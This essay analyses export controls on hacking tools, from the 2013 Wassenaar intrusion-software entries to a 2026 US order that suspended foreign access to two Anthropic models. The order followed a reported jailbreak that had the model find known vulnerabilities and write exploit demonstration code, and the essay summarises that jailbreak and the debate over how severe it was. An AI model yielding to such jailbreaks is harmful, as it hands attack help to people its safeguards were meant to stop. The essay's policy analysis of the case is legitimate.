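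Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning programs designed to send out other people's data without their informed permission. This definition would have fit spyware well, since a government gains little from infecting a phone if it gets no data back. It would also have left most defensive tools uncontrolled. It would not have covered software meant only to destroy data or shut down a hospital, but the 2013 entries weren't written mainly for such software either.

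### The 2015 American draft

EU countries applied the entries from the start of 2015. Privacy International reports that US officials at first thought only a handful of technologies would need a licence. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions available. The bureau would by default deny licences for products that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", where a rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence. It could also demand parts of the source code.

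BIS wrote in the draft that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Researchers read this as a control on their daily work, so BIS published answers to their questions. The Dartmouth computer scientist Bratus (2015) explained in a detailed reply why the answers did not reassure him. BIS said a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence, but would need one to send unpublished know-how for making an exploit work reliably.

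So an American researcher could email an exploit to a colleague in Berlin, but might need a licence to attach notes on how to get it past the target's defences. Explaining the same thing to a foreign graduate student in the next room could also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Bratus argued that software makers need these explanations most, because they prioritise flaws that attackers can exploit despite existing protections. A maker that receives only the exploit may write a patch that blocks it but leaves the underlying flaw.

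BIS replied in part that its rules did not cover information meant for publication. That protected conference talks but not research done under a confidentiality agreement. It also did not protect research on flaws in industrial equipment that nobody could safely publish because the equipment's owners could not fix them quickly.

Large companies had a different problem, because the draft had no exception for transfers within a company. Bratus quotes an example from Iván Arce, a founder of the security firm Core Security, in which an American company's foreign subsidiary wants to know whether its 3,000 devices can be attacked through a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters owns a testing tool with the right exploit but would need a licence to send it, and attackers could break in during the days or weeks of waiting. Martin and Willis (2015), of Google's legal and browser security teams, wrote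 that Google might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the controls could cover emails, bug reports and some conversations between engineers in different countries. They said nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it.

BIS received almost 300 comments. Some critics strongly supported the rule's original purpose. In joint comments, EFF (2015) and other groups documented abuses of exported spyware and proposed ways to narrow the rule. In an earlier post, EFF contrasted the draft with Britain's version, which did not cover vulnerability reporting or fuzzing. The wording agreed in Vienna was already too broad, and the BIS draft made it worse.

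### The hacking contest in Japan

In 2015 the computer company HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Japan where researchers break into phones for prizes. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought the winning exploits and immediately passed them to the phones' makers. Threatpost reports that HP could find no quick way to get licences for these real-time transfers, and that it had reportedly spent over a million dollars on legal advice about the controls, a figure HP did not confirm.

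Critics of the American draft often cited the contest, but HP's decision was about Japan's rules, which were already in force. Both HP and the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, found Canada's version of the same entries much clearer. Some of the caution also came from misunderstanding. The Zero Day Initiative told entrants before an earlier contest that year that exploits were export-controlled items, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015), although exploits had been deliberately left off the lists.

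Zero Day Initiative's *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017) invited entries by 30 October, more than a month before Wassenaar's members narrowed the controls. Such contests were therefore still possible under the old text, but it made them expensive and uncertain enough that one large company stayed away. A small firm could not have paid for the same legal advice.

### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 rule

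The US government gave up on the draft and tried to change the international text. According to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016), a State Department official told Congress in January 2016, "If I had the information I had today, clearly we would have negotiated differently". Defense Daily's *U.S. Unsuccessful In Renegotiating Wassenaar International Intrusion Software Export Controls* reports that other members refused the changes that December. They accepted a revised text a year later.

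| Item | 2013 entries | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit or a spyware program by itself | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| A system that runs spyware on victims' phones | Controlled | Controlled |
| A sandbox that communicates with captured malware | Arguably controlled | Probably not, because "command and control" replaced the broader wording |
| A tool specially designed to generate exploits | Controlled | Controlled |
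| Unpublished know-how sent to a software maker to get a flaw fixed | Controlled | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| The same know-how sent to another researcher for general study | Controlled | Still controlled |
| A program that only installs authorised updates | Arguably controlled | Exempt |

A matching exemption covers incident response, meaning the exchange of necessary information with the people handling a security incident. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) reports that Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, welcomed the new wording because researchers could share such information across borders without a licence.

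The US took almost four more years to write its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added the revised entries to the American control list and created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter that meets the exception's conditions can send the controlled tools and know-how without applying for a licence.

| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
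|---|---|
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No |
| A government body, or someone acting for one, in a country on any of five lists of concern, such as China, Russia or Saudi Arabia | No, apart from narrow allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private person or company in a country on the national security or arms embargo list, such as China or Russia | Only if it is a bank, insurer, hospital or American-owned subsidiary, or for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
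| Anyone else | Yes |
| Any recipient, if the exporter has reason to know the tool will be used on a system without its owner's permission | No |

An exporter that can't use ACE may still apply for a licence. The last row concerns permission from the system's owner, which the 2013 definition left out. An American firm may send its testing tool to a bank in Shanghai for use on the bank's own network, but not if the firm has reason to know that the bank will lend the tool to hackers.

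BIS expected the new rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. Under the 2015 draft, Google had feared that it alone would need thousands. BIS put the yearly cost at $2,520, which covers half an hour per application at $30 an hour. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, which it must be, because it leaves out the work of deciding whether a licence is needed. BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better number.

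Only 12 people or organisations commented this time. One objected that exporters would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw with them. BIS kept the requirement, saying in the Federal Register (2022) that hostile governments could otherwise get the tools through intermediaries. It also closed a loophole that let a seller add encryption to a hacking tool and export it under the looser encryption exception.

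The American controls took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the US agreed to them. If open-weight developers keep catching up within five to seven months, they could match more than a dozen successive models during a delay of that length.

### What happened to the spyware companies

EU governments refused few of the early applications. In 2017, journalists at the Dutch news site The Correspondent obtained partial records from those governments. They counted at least 317 licences granted for surveillance technology and 14 refusals since 2014, a refusal rate of about 4%. The count includes equipment other than intrusion tools, and some companies may not have applied because they expected a refusal.

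Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies. In 2014 Italy halted its exports over human rights concerns but relented after the company lobbied officials. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, including evidence of sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. In spring 2016 Italy revoked the company's general export licence, so Hacking Team had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. The controls allowed Italy to act quickly, but officials revoked the licence only after the leak had exposed the company's customers.

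A new owner later renamed the company Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security company Kaspersky reported finding Memento's new spyware, Dante, and linked it to a group that had attacked Russian organisations through a zero-day in Chrome. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's product.

The FinFisher case led to criminal charges. In 2012, before the new entries existed, British officials told the Gamma group that its FinSpy spyware needed an export licence because it contained controlled encryption. By then a related company in Munich, FinFisher, was also developing and selling the product. Germany said it had issued no licences for such software since 2015, yet researchers kept finding new versions of FinSpy abroad, including one in 2017 on a fake website aimed at Turkey's opposition.

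Campaign groups filed a complaint in 2019, and prosecutors raided the company the next year. It filed for insolvency in 2022, after prosecutors moved to seize its accounts. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkish intelligence without a licence, in a deal worth about €5 million that allegedly went through a Bulgarian company. An export rule can therefore help close a business that evades it. But the alleged sale took place in 2015, so any victims had gone without protection for years.

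In September 2021 a new EU regulation extended export controls to cyber-surveillance products that aren't on any control list. A company needs a licence if its government warns it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that learns of such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The rule can cover products that the drafters of a list didn't foresee, but it doesn't stop a sale that the exporter's government wants to allow. Greek officials later acknowledged that in November 2021 Greece had licensed exports by Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware. Madagascar's government was among the buyers.

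Israel's NSO Group also had licences from the country's defence ministry to export Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without the owner touching anything. NSO could therefore comply with export law while its customers spied on journalists and opposition politicians.

### Controls on products and sanctions on firms

In November 2021 the US put NSO and another Israeli spyware maker, Candiru, on the Entity List. The 2013 entries require sellers of the products they describe to get permission from their own governments. The Entity List instead bars American suppliers from sending goods, software or technology to a named company without a licence. BIS can list a company even if that company's own government approves every sale, and it doesn't have to define intrusion software to do so.

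The listing seems to have hurt NSO more than years of licensing had. Within weeks Moody's, a credit-rating agency, warned that the company might default on its debts. Israel also cut its list of countries to which cyber companies could freely market their products, from 102 to 37. In 2022 an American defence contractor dropped its plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. But NSO survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025.

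The US went further with Intellexa. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in 2023, and in March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on the company and its founder, which froze any US assets they had and barred Americans from doing business with them. The security company Recorded Future saw less activity from Intellexa's Predator spyware afterwards, but in June 2025 it reported a revival and a probable new customer in Mozambique. Intellexa operated through companies in several countries, which made it harder to cut off.

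Studies of the whole market give little sign that it shrank. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. Google's threat analysts caught attackers using 25 zero-days in 2023 and attributed 20 of them to commercial spyware vendors. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, another think tank, identified 435 companies, investors and people connected with the trade in 42 countries, and described how vendors changed names and moved between jurisdictions.

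Better detection probably explains some of these numbers, and nobody knows how large the market would have become without controls. But the evidence suggests that licensing rarely stopped a sale that the exporting government was willing to allow. Sanctions hurt individual firms more, but those firms' customers could often find another seller.

### Which drafting lessons carry over to models

A rule on AI models should include the 2017 exemptions from the start. If a Canadian researcher finds a jailbreak for an American model, the developer should be able to discuss it in full without first asking a lawyer. A hospital abroad should likewise be able to get help from a restricted model during a cyberattack without waiting for legal advice. The 2017 wording leaves out researchers who compare techniques before they have a particular flaw to fix, and the exemptions for AI models should cover them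 too.

Whether the target's owner has given permission is also relevant to AI models, and checking for it may work better for hosted models than it did for spyware. A hosted model's provider can see requests and ask for proof that the customer controls the target, while a company that exports a hacking tool may never learn how the buyer uses it. The developer of an open-weight model knows less than the spyware seller did, because it doesn't know who the users are.

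The phrase "specially designed" makes the controls too narrow for some AI models, whereas the problem for defenders in 2015 was excessive breadth. The phrase could cover a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find exploitable flaws, but it fits Mythos Preview poorly because that model's hacking skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning. A definition based on technique would catch ordinary security tools, and one based on the designer's purpose would miss some of the most capable models. Testing what a model can do avoids both problems if officials keep the test up to date.

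The distinction between an exploit and the system that generates it is still useful. If officials controlled every exploit a model wrote, defenders would again need licences for ordinary bug reports. Officials could instead restrict access to the model and let people share its individual findings across borders without a licence.

Other lessons from spyware don't apply to AI models. Spyware companies sell to a modest number of governments, which need continuing support because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that the spyware depends on. A government that shuts down a spyware company can therefore weaken products the company has already sold. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs no further help from its developer.

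Sanctions on developers have a similar limit. The US put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing restricts what Americans may send to Z.ai but doesn't stop anyone from downloading the models Z.ai publishes.

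## Whether export law can reach a model used over the internet

The encryption and spyware rules covered things that a seller sends to a customer, such as a program or a control system. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stayed on servers, and their users received only answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department still used an export control to stop foreigners from using the models. No court has decided whether it had the power to do so.

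### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June it received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A customer later said in a lawsuit that Anthropic had around 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

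Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains why checking nationality is hard. Many requests come from other companies' software or from automated agents, without anyone logging in to Anthropic's site. For example, a sales tool in Ohio might pass on a question from an employee in Poland, and Anthropic might see only the American company's account.

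The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from accessing the models. Britain's AISI, which had been testing them, lost access too, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved institutions and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew all the controls. He cited a new BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk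 that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work alongside the official testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its intelligence on attackers before publishing it, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

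By 30 June the order had been lifted, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners in the US and abroad. Since a licence was no longer required, officials' remaining influence over the model depended entirely on Anthropic's cooperation.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. By his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead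 of safety.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. It said the method had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general rule.

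By 30 June Anthropic had tested this more carefully. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Amazon had reported. Amazon had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. All eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5.

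These tests are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous, since a foreign spy could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7. They are weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique, because matching the results in one report doesn't show the technique's limits. But the government has published nothing to support Sacks's stronger claim.

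Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was asked about the evidence at a House hearing in July and would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, makes such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department treated as inadequate in its letter. However, they may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

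The two accounts of the alleged refusal may both be true. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic would have had reason to resist if it had seen only a minor finding. Still, it built a classifier against this technique in less than three weeks, so it could have offered a repair. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

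Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other tools already offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since the method was little more than asking the model to look for flaws in some code and fix them. A scale like this would have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though, which all have models or cloud services to sell.

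### The powers Lutnick cited

One of the two legal grounds in the letter was section 744.22 of the EAR (15 C.F.R. 744.22). It allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about this risk, but calls it unprecedented to use such grounds for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

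If the danger was a hidden buyer, nationality was a poor way to find one. The government could argue that an order limited to users in China would achieve little, because a Chinese agency might open an account through a company in Singapore. Such an order would also hardly have changed anything because Anthropic's terms already excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. But the agency could just as well register a company in Delaware, and the letter did not require a licence to serve an American company.

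The fear of diversion may also explain why the order included Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber blocks for that model's vetted users, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Semafor reports a separate American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. Reviewing the partner list could have addressed that concern.

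Lutnick's other ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4817) on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section allows interim controls, such as notifying a company that it needs a licence, so the department could use a letter. It is less clear that the department could skip the steps that come first. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions about this on 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency process and public notice that they believed the law requires before officials can identify a technology as emerging.

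Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't require one. His answer doesn't explain how officials decided that Fable 5 was an emerging technology. At the time, BIS was using ordinary rulemaking for other technologies under the same section. *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that a draft rule reached the White House for review on 4 June, eight days before the letter.

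### Weights, outputs or access

Neither power applies unless Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities.

| Possible export | Does a user of the hosted model receive it? | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main problem for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | Foreign staff and data centres that handle them | Ordinary users never touch them |
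| The outputs | Yes | Foreign users whose answers contain controlled know-how | Most answers contain none |
| Access to the running model | Yes | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are a file that somebody can copy and send abroad. Showing them to a foreign engineer in California is probably a deemed export. The AI Diffusion Rule's control-list entry for weights was still formally in place in June, though BIS had promised not to enforce it. But a control on weights would not have applied to Fable's customers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

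Lutnick's letter named the models themselves instead of their weights or source code. This was new, according to Mayer Brown, and it raises a problem of definition. The EAR control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for making a missile part, for example, count as technology because they are required to produce the part. The letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Fable 5.

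The second theory solves that problem by looking at each answer. If Fable explains to a user in Brazil how to develop a tool that generates and delivers exploits, the user has clearly received the explanation, and it may be controlled technology because such tools are on the control list. But the theory covers little. The intrusion-software entries leave out exploits themselves, an exception lets exporters send what the entries do cover to most private users abroad, and the great majority of Fable's answers had nothing to do with hacking.

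The second theory could still support a blanket ban if officials thought Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the few controlled answers. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the order this way, so the argument would again depend on how serious the jailbreak was. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not mention individual outputs. It adds that a ban on answers the model has not yet written would restrict only potential access to technology, which BIS does not count as a release.

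The remaining question is whether access to a model counts as an export. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal some of that technology or code. Briefly seeing a machine is not enough if the viewer learns nothing about how it works. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

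BIS had also taken a consistent view of cloud services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the opinions allowed a company to host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Fable 5 appears to meet these conditions unless some of its answers count as controlled technology.

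The government's best argument for the access theory is distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of Fable's answers, access gives away some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. Skilled people can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By that reasoning, the risk of distillation shouldn't make a model's answer count as a release.

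This comparison works well for a foreigner in California but less well for one in Canada, because sending object code out of the country is an export under the ordinary rule. But a user in Canada doesn't receive object code from a hosted model either. Distillation produces a new model that imitates the old one, without recovering the old model's weights. It is therefore a good reason to want a law on access, but it does little to show that existing law already covers access.

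The access theory therefore has the weakest legal basis, but it is the only one broad enough to justify an order that kept foreigners from using Fable. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that the letter didn't cover ordinary use, because it referred to exporting and releasing the models. But wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so the company's managers had little reason to try that argument that Friday evening.

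The November rule on renting advanced chips suggests that BIS is not confident that using a computer over the internet is an export, since it could have said so directly in the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as an end-use control on the hardware, so the licence is for the chips and not for using them remotely. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it.

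### Published software and free speech

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software, since so many people were using Fable 5. This seems doubtful, because the exclusion covers software that people can obtain and pass on freely, and Fable 5 subscribers could not pass on the model. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public. The exclusion fits open weights much better, so Anthropic would have had a stronger legal defence if it had let everyone download Fable 5.

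A different objection concerns speech. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions, forbids controls on "informational materials", a category meant to protect things like books and films. One litigant argued that Fable and its answers qualify. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and the export rules made under it have no such limit. The argument would therefore help only if a court found that the order really depended on emergency powers.

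The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so it would not need to classify access to a model as an export. That might have made it the better agency for the job, but the Harvard Law Review considers this route legally weaker, mostly because of the protection for informational materials. No single American law clearly allows officials to cut off foreign users of a hosted model.

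A First Amendment claim would not depend on which statute the government used. A model's answers are easier to present as speech than its weights, because most answers are text that people asked to read. A court might protect an essay on contract law but not a working exploit, and the order blocked both. If judges applied the standard from *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires a quick decision and prompt court review, a ban "until further notice" would be hard to defend. They might instead treat the order as a rule about a commercial service, and the government would then have a much easier standard to meet.

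### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, raised the speech objection. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law.

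The court never ruled because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Anthropic knew more about the facts than Legion and had lost more, but it did not join the suit. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A long case against the Commerce Department would have kept its best models offline while investors were evaluating the company.

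Congress could settle the access question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the 2018 law. According to the summary on BillTrack50, remote access means a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is, if it poses a serious risk to national security. The access could be deliberate, reckless or negligent. A Canadian using a restricted model on a server in Oregon would seem to fit this definition.

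The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate's banking committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after 13 January. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The announcement from McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), said the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access.

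Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write bills granting a power that an agency already has, and courts give little weight to bills that haven't passed. The cloud opinions are stronger evidence, because BIS wrote them and companies have relied on them for years.

The bill would give an order like Lutnick's a stronger legal basis, but it would not have fixed the other problems with the June order. Officials would still have to show that a model is an item they can control, and the bill does not set a level of hacking ability at which control begins.

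### Stop first, argue later

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument for the government's order. The argument is that when officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and assess the technical merits afterwards. The order led Anthropic to shut down both models within hours, three days after their release, whereas the American rules on intrusion software took more than eight years.

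But the second half of that bargain never happened. The government withdrew the order without publishing its evidence, and Legion withdrew its suit, so the technical dispute was never settled in public. The members of Congress who wrote on 18 June had asked what criteria the models had to meet to be restored and whether officials had held other developers to the same standard. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The evidence about this jailbreak indicates that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, which makes an order that singles out one company harder to justify.

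The order was also poorly targeted. Officials were worried about foreign military intelligence, but an American hospital lost the model along with everyone else. They could have asked Anthropic to send all requests involving code review to Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but it would have closed the gap for Americans and foreigners alike and left the rest of the model running. According to Sacks, officials did ask for a fix first. Export law governs who may receive an item, so it gave them no obvious way to order a change to a safeguard if Anthropic refused.

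The order took 18 days from defenders' head start, which turned out to last about five to seven months, so they lost roughly a tenth of it. Approved American institutions lost less because they could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, as did people who could make do with Anthropic's older models. The order did more harm to foreign defenders such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, because it interrupted their talks with Anthropic. AISI lost time it could have spent looking for the kind of weakness that worried the US government.

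A better procedure could still be fast. BIS could issue an emergency letter that expires after two weeks unless officials give the developer written reasons and a chance to answer them before an independent reviewer. For longer restrictions, Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that don't yet have their own entry. BIS would publish the technical features that make a model a concern, and the same rule would apply to every developer. BIS would still need authority over remote access for the rule to cover hosted models.

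Kessler told the House hearing that he expects the government to develop more rules on releasing advanced models, and that Trump's June order is the framework for now. He also said that developers who avoid the order's voluntary review now know that BIS has other tools. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. The threat of BIS action works because a developer loses more by waiting for a court ruling than by giving in, even if it would probably win. As long as each dispute ends in a deal within a few weeks, no court will rule on whether access is an export.
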